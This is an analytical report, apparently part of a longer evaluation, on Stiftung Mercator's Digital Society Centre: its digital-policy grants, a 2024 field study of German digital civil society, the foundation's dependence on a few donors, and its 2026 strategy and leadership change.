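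The grant to interface was well timed. When it began, the EU had not yet formally adopted the DSA, and Germany still had to decide which authority would supervise platforms and how. The grant ended in March 2024, a month after the DSA began to apply in full and two months before Germany's implementing law took effect. For 75,000 euros a year, roughly the cost of one researcher, the foundation had someone working on German platform supervision for almost the whole time politicians were deciding how to organize it. The grant record gives only the project's aim, so it doesn't show whether they followed interface's proposals.

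The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, worked on a later stage of the same law. The researchers' right to platform data is of little use without methods for choosing what data to request and identifying risks in large numbers of videos. The institute was to develop such methods using audiovisual content from two German elections, and to recommend ways of reducing the risks. Such projects depend on timetables set by others. The EU's detailed rules on access to non-public platform data took effect only in October 2025, three months before the project ended.

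Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that supports democratic participation, received the largest of these grants. It analyses online information around European elections and wants its findings to help authorities apply the DSA and the AI Act. The three-year term makes sense because enforcing a law takes longer than passing one. But the findings will lose much of their practical use if the EU substantially weakens the two laws before the end of 2028.

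Rebalance Now and Finanzwende Recherche work on corporate power, a subject that became more prominent in the program from 2024. Rebalance Now campaigns against monopolies, and its grant of 100,000 euros helped it build expertise and contacts. Finanzwende Recherche, the research arm of a group that campaigns for financial reform, studied the expansion of large technology companies into finance. Its first grant paid for studies, background talks and training to make people aware of the problem. The second, almost twice as large, pays for proposals on supervision and competition law. Financial supervisors and competition authorities have separate powers, so a good proposal may need the support of both.

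The purchasing grant went to an association of purchasing and logistics professionals, an unusual partner for a digital policy program. The association is to work with administrators, researchers, companies and civil society groups to propose how German authorities can buy technology more strategically and depend less on particular suppliers. Some of these changes may need new rules, but public buyers can often change the requirements in their next contract without new legislation.

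## The 2024 field study and the strategy from 2026

In 2024 Stiftung Mercator's Digital Society Centre published *Die Digitalpolitische Zivilgesellschaft*, subtitled "Ein Feld wird erwachsen" ("a field grows up"). The study covers non-profit groups in Germany that try to shape laws and public decisions on digital technology, including groups the centre funds. It includes campaigns and court cases if they aim to change policy.

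Carla Hustedt's biography in the study includes a rare total for the Centre, 44 projects worth 34 million euros since autumn 2020. That is roughly 10 million euros a year, about a sixth of what the foundation usually approves. The grant for Agora Digitale Transformation equals a quarter of the total.

### Eleven interviews

Simon Höher, a strategy consultant who also works for the think tank Dark Matter Labs, wrote the study with Peter Bihr, an adviser on technology policy. Hustedt edited it. Höher and Bihr read the existing literature and held long, open conversations with eleven people. Some worked in the field, some had an overview of it, and others came from comparable fields such as climate policy. The eleven included Markus Beckedahl of netzpolitik.org, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, and Jack Gallastegui of the European Climate Foundation.

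The interviewees chose which topics to discuss. Höher and Bihr then sorted the answers under purpose, power, relationships and resources, four headings from a framework for changing complex systems. They added findings from an internal Mercator project and from a survey of grants that seven international foundations had commissioned. They plan a comparable study after about five years, which could show whether the field has changed.

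The study is good evidence of how the field looks to well-connected people working in it, but eleven interviews cannot show how common their views are. The study calls for more quantitative data and a wider range of interviewees, including politicians and activists. It also acknowledges that it gave too little space to diversity and to the communities that digital rights groups are supposed to represent.

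The study is weaker evidence on whether the field deserves more money. The Centre commissioned it, and Bihr was the Centre's special adviser. He had also been interim director of the European AI & Society Fund, whose steering committee Hustedt chairs. At least two interviewees, Catherine Miller of that fund and Anna Wohlfarth of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, worked for organisations that the foundation had supported. The study quotes interviewees anonymously, but they knew they were talking to people close to a major funder. Their complaints about funders and their own field are therefore more credible than their case for the field's importance.

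### Relationships, skills, capacity and money

Höher and Bihr describe a field of close-knit groups whose members trust each other and know their subject but take limited interest in other groups. Newcomers meet some resistance. Their main counterexample is F5, an alliance of AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia Deutschland, Reporters Without Borders, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which goes to court over civil rights. They attribute the alliance's strength to years of trust between members who do not compete with each other. If they are right, other groups will find it hard to copy F5 quickly. A new and more pragmatic generation is joining the field, but it has produced no mass movement like Fridays for Future, the school strikes for the climate.

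Many groups grew out of technical subcultures, and their staff often trained in technology, law or political science. According to the study, the groups analyse problems well but often have a poor grasp of political procedure, so politicians find their recommendations harder to use than those of company lobbyists. They also struggle to interest the public in abstract subjects such as data protection. Funders are partly to blame for this, since only 14 percent of the grants in the seven foundations' survey were for campaigns, public narratives or outreach.

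According to the 2024 field study, digital policy differs from climate policy, where politicians more often lack the will to act than the knowledge. This would favour the foundation's method of paying for expertise. But the study also reports that digital specialists in parliament often have little influence in their own parties because the subject brings them little prestige, a problem that better policy papers would not solve.

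Reporting to funders takes up much of the groups' capacity. Some organisations devote whole jobs to it, and they may measure things that turn out not to matter. The groups also lack a common idea of what they are working toward, which makes it harder to divide the work among them.

The seven foundations gave 390 million dollars for climate work in 2021 and 126 million for data and digital rights. Because these seven are among the main funders of digital rights in Europe, the gap across all foundations is probably wider. Still, Germany received the third most digital funding in the world in 2021 and 2022, behind the United States and Britain, and Hustedt calls German groups comparatively well funded. According to the study, the EU lobbying budgets of the five largest American technology companies grew about tenfold in ten years, and civil society could probably never match this spending. The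 study recommends better coordination instead, since groups without a commercial interest often have more political legitimacy.

### What the study asks of funders

Höher and Bihr want funders to think about the field as a whole, and they make three recommendations:

- Funders should support coalitions and networks in which several organisations share money, staff and expertise. They should also be ready to mediate when aims clash.
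- They should pay for training in communication, political analysis and the practical application of digital laws. Not every group needs all of these skills.
- They should judge projects more by their actual effects, including unexpected ones, and look back more than once.

The 2024 field study describes core funding as an improvement on project grants but argues that it still concentrates too much on individual organisations. The Centre has followed the study's advice only in part. Its 2025 grant to AlgorithmWatch was core funding for a single organisation, although the grant's emphasis on public attention fits the recommendation on communication.

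Counting workshops or publications would miss the confidential conversations between experts and politicians, which several interviewees thought were especially effective. The advice on evaluation responds to this difficulty. But if a funder and a partner decide afterwards what counts as success, they will usually find some, and the advice is to keep clear criteria alongside the more flexible method. Outsiders would also need to see the results, or the new approach would make programs like the Centre's even harder to assess.

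### Dependence on a few foundations

Höher and Bihr acknowledge that German funding for groups that criticise concentrated power in the technology industry comes from only a few sources, and they call for more diverse and stable support. They also warn that global funders regularly change their priorities, which can endanger the work of local organisations.

A subtler danger is that a group will avoid positions its funder might dislike, even if nobody asks it to. The study contains no evidence that Stiftung Mercator has pressured a partner to do this, but self-censorship is hard to detect.

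The foundation depends on a few donors too. According to the Lobbyregister's *Stiftung Mercator GmbH* (2026), it received about 58.6 million euros in donations in 2025. The Cambiata Stiftung in Zurich gave 48.6 million of this and the Meridian Stiftung in Essen gave 10 million. Both hold wealth from the Schmidt family, so a digital rights group with a Mercator grant ultimately relies on one family's fortune. This has made the funding steady, and the foundation describes its planned grants as already covered by pledges in a management report audited by Dr. Wassermann Audit GmbH. But a few people could still decide to spend the money on something else.

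In her foreword to the study, Hustedt promises that the Centre will keep questioning its role as a funder and the power that comes with it. The promise is welcome but is not a safeguard. Long grant terms offer more protection, as does joint funding, because no single foundation can then close an organisation by leaving. When three foundations jointly funded the Humboldt Institute, Astrid Kuhn of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie said the aim was to make room for independent research, according to idw, a science news service. Joint funding offers less protection if the foundations want much the same things.

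Other sources of money have their own problems. Technology companies have an interest in the results, and governments can withdraw grants after an election. Small donations from many people would probably give a group the most freedom, but most digital policy groups lack the public attention needed to attract them.

The study's advice could even deepen the dependence, because a foundation that assembles coalitions and mediates their disputes has more say over a field than one that only pays for separate projects. So the objection holds, at least for groups without other large sources of income, though foundations can limit the problem without removing it.

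### The recommendations of March 2025

The foundation sent its recommendations for the next government to members of parliament on 13 March 2025, three weeks after the federal election. The Lobbyregister lists the subject as digital sovereignty and European digital regulation. The recipients formally belonged to the outgoing parliament, because the new one first met on 25 March, but the parties were negotiating their coalition at the time. The next day, the Agora sent its own paper on shared IT infrastructure.

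The register contains a one-sentence summary of the paper. The argument for planning innovation policy at the European level is that Germany alone would struggle to support alternatives to the largest cloud and AI providers, which spread their costs over customers worldwide. A European policy offers a larger market, but governments must agree on which projects to support and where to put them.

The summary gives no figure for investment in digital infrastructure and does not specify whether the foundation meant networks, data centres or shared software. The type of infrastructure matters for sovereignty because a government that spends heavily on digital services can become more dependent on the companies that supply them.

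The request to direct innovation toward social needs continues the Centre's earlier criticism of technology for its own sake. Even for those who agree with it, the request is hard to apply because someone has to decide which needs come first. Public authorities could set these priorities partly through their own purchasing.

The request to implement and enforce EU digital law is the most concrete, because the laws already exist. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, so the German government's main role is to give its own authorities enough staff and powers and to support the Commission when companies or foreign governments object.

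The summary has more about investment and less about individuals than the Centre's five demands of 2022. It does not mention a legal right for civil society to take part or a way for people to challenge automated decisions. The full paper may cover both, but the foundation did not put them among the main points.

### The new aims for the program

In January 2026 Stiftung Mercator announced its five-year 2026 strategy. The foundation kept all four program areas and gave the Digital Society Centre three tasks: to advance the state's digital transformation so that the state can better act in the public interest, to curb platform business models that undermine democratic processes, and to connect digital policy with other fields and wider public debates.

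In its annual report for 2025, Stiftung Mercator adds competition policy (rules against monopolies and the abuse of market power) to its aims. The Centre is to promote measures that limit the power of a small number of corporations and reduce "structural dependencies". The table below compares these aims with those of 2021.

| Subject | Aim in 2021 | Aim from 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Help adapt the basic principles of social coexistence | No separate aim | Dropped as an aim |
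| Democracy | Defend it against negative consequences of the digital society | Curb platform business models that undermine it | Narrowed |
| Public debate | Increase people's ability and willingness to take part | Connect digital policy with wider debates | Recast |
| The state | None | Digital transformation in the public interest | Added |
| Market power | None | Competition policy against concentrated power | Added |

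Part of the aim on norms remains. In its description of itself, Stiftung Mercator still says it wants a digital transformation "grounded in fundamental rights". But fundamental rights are now a standard for the work, whereas in 2021 the Centre set out to help adapt society's principles. The change suits a period in which the EU has turned many of those principles into law and the difficult part is applying them.

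The aim on democracy has become easier to act on because regulators can investigate a business model. If a platform earns more when people stay longer, and anger keeps them there, rules on advertising, recommendations or market power might change its incentive, but removing individual posts will not. The narrower aim also has a drawback, because some threats to democracy come from governments or political groups that merely use the platforms.

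The aim on public debate has changed most in character. In 2021 it focused on citizens, whereas the new aim is mainly for the policy field to reach beyond its own specialists. Grants still support work on participation, though. In 2025 the Centre approved 100,000 euros for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, an association of computer scientists, to develop a forum for young people on digital policy.

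The 2026 strategy mostly confirmed a direction that the program had already taken, since work on the added aims began before the strategy stated them. The Agora had worked on digital government for years, and the Centre had already funded projects on competition. In April 2024, the field study's foreword and imprint listed platform regulation and the modernisation of public institutions as part of the Centre's work. They also listed making digital technology more sustainable, which is not among the new tasks.

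The same evidence gives reason to doubt that the study caused the new strategy. Hustedt intended it to inform grant decisions, and its call for groups to leave their silos resembles the new task of linking digital policy with other fields. But the Centre had already complained about such silos in 2022, and the foundation does not credit the study when it explains the revision.

### Where AI fits

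AI is no longer central to the program's reasoning. In an older background text, Stiftung Mercator gave AI as a main reason for working on digital society. It warned that people could use AI systems to manipulate elections, and said that new machine-learning applications far exceeded even complex human abilities. It concluded that society should help shape AI and limit its harms. In 2024 the Centre still had a separate topic on the growing use of AI in areas that affect people's participation in society. The tasks announced in January 2026 do not mention AI.

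The Centre still works on AI. An AI transparency register for public administration falls under its work on the digital state, and extending the Digital Markets Act to generative AI falls under its work on competition policy. Stiftung Mercator also invited Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Europe, to the August 2026 discussion on AI and asked whether Europe could manage without the large American cloud companies.

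Spreading AI across the aims makes sense because it now affects all of them. But a proposal on the safety of the most capable AI models doesn't clearly fit any of them. An applicant would have to present it as a question of state capacity, market power or democracy, even if the main danger is that the models behave in ways nobody intended.

### Reasons for the revision

The foundation gives the political environment as its main reason for the revision. In the annual report, its executive board writes that the space for politically active civil society is shrinking in Germany too. Partners face growing pressure to justify their work and find money, which the board considers harder since the 2025 election. It presents the new strategy as a way to react faster and learn across program areas.

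These reasons are plausible, though the preface contains no figures or cases to support them. They also explain the foundation's overall strategy better than they explain its digital aims. Pressure on civil society would be a good reason for more core funding or legal help, but it does not explain a turn to digital administration. The timing needs less explanation, because MERCATOR 2025 was due to end anyway.

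Dependence on a few companies explains the turn to competition policy more directly. If public authorities and political debate rely on the same small group of suppliers, rules for individual products leave much of those suppliers' power intact. In 2022, Hustedt had already criticised the concentration of knowledge in a few companies, so this concern also predates the election. The interest in a capable state probably also comes from the foundation's general aims, which include helping public institutions make and carry out decisions.

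Lack of money was not a reason. In its management report for 2025, the foundation expects to spend more in 2026 because its strategy provides for more grants. It also expects protecting democratic principles in the digital sphere to become more important, but gives no budget for the Digital Society Centre.

### From Rohe to Grotewold

The foundation's leadership changed in the same month that the strategy took effect. Stiftung Mercator (2025) announced in June 2025 that Lars Grotewold would succeed Wolfgang Rohe, who was retiring. Grotewold, a molecular biologist by training, had built up the foundation's climate program since 2009 and had also been acting director of the Europe in the World program for more than a year. The chairman of the foundation's advisory board credited Rohe with a significant part in developing the Digital Society Centre.

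The foundation revised its strategy during 2025, while Rohe was still in charge, so the new strategy is not Grotewold's alone. Grotewold took part at least as director of the climate program, which refined its own goals that year. As the designated chairman, he may well have had a say in the rest.

The new chairman's stated priorities are organisational agility, informed risk-taking and learning across programs. These fit the Centre's task of linking digital policy with other fields. His career offers a model for that task, since climate policy also had to spread from specialists into energy, transport and finance. He replaces a chairman who helped to build the digital program, while his own record is mostly in another field.
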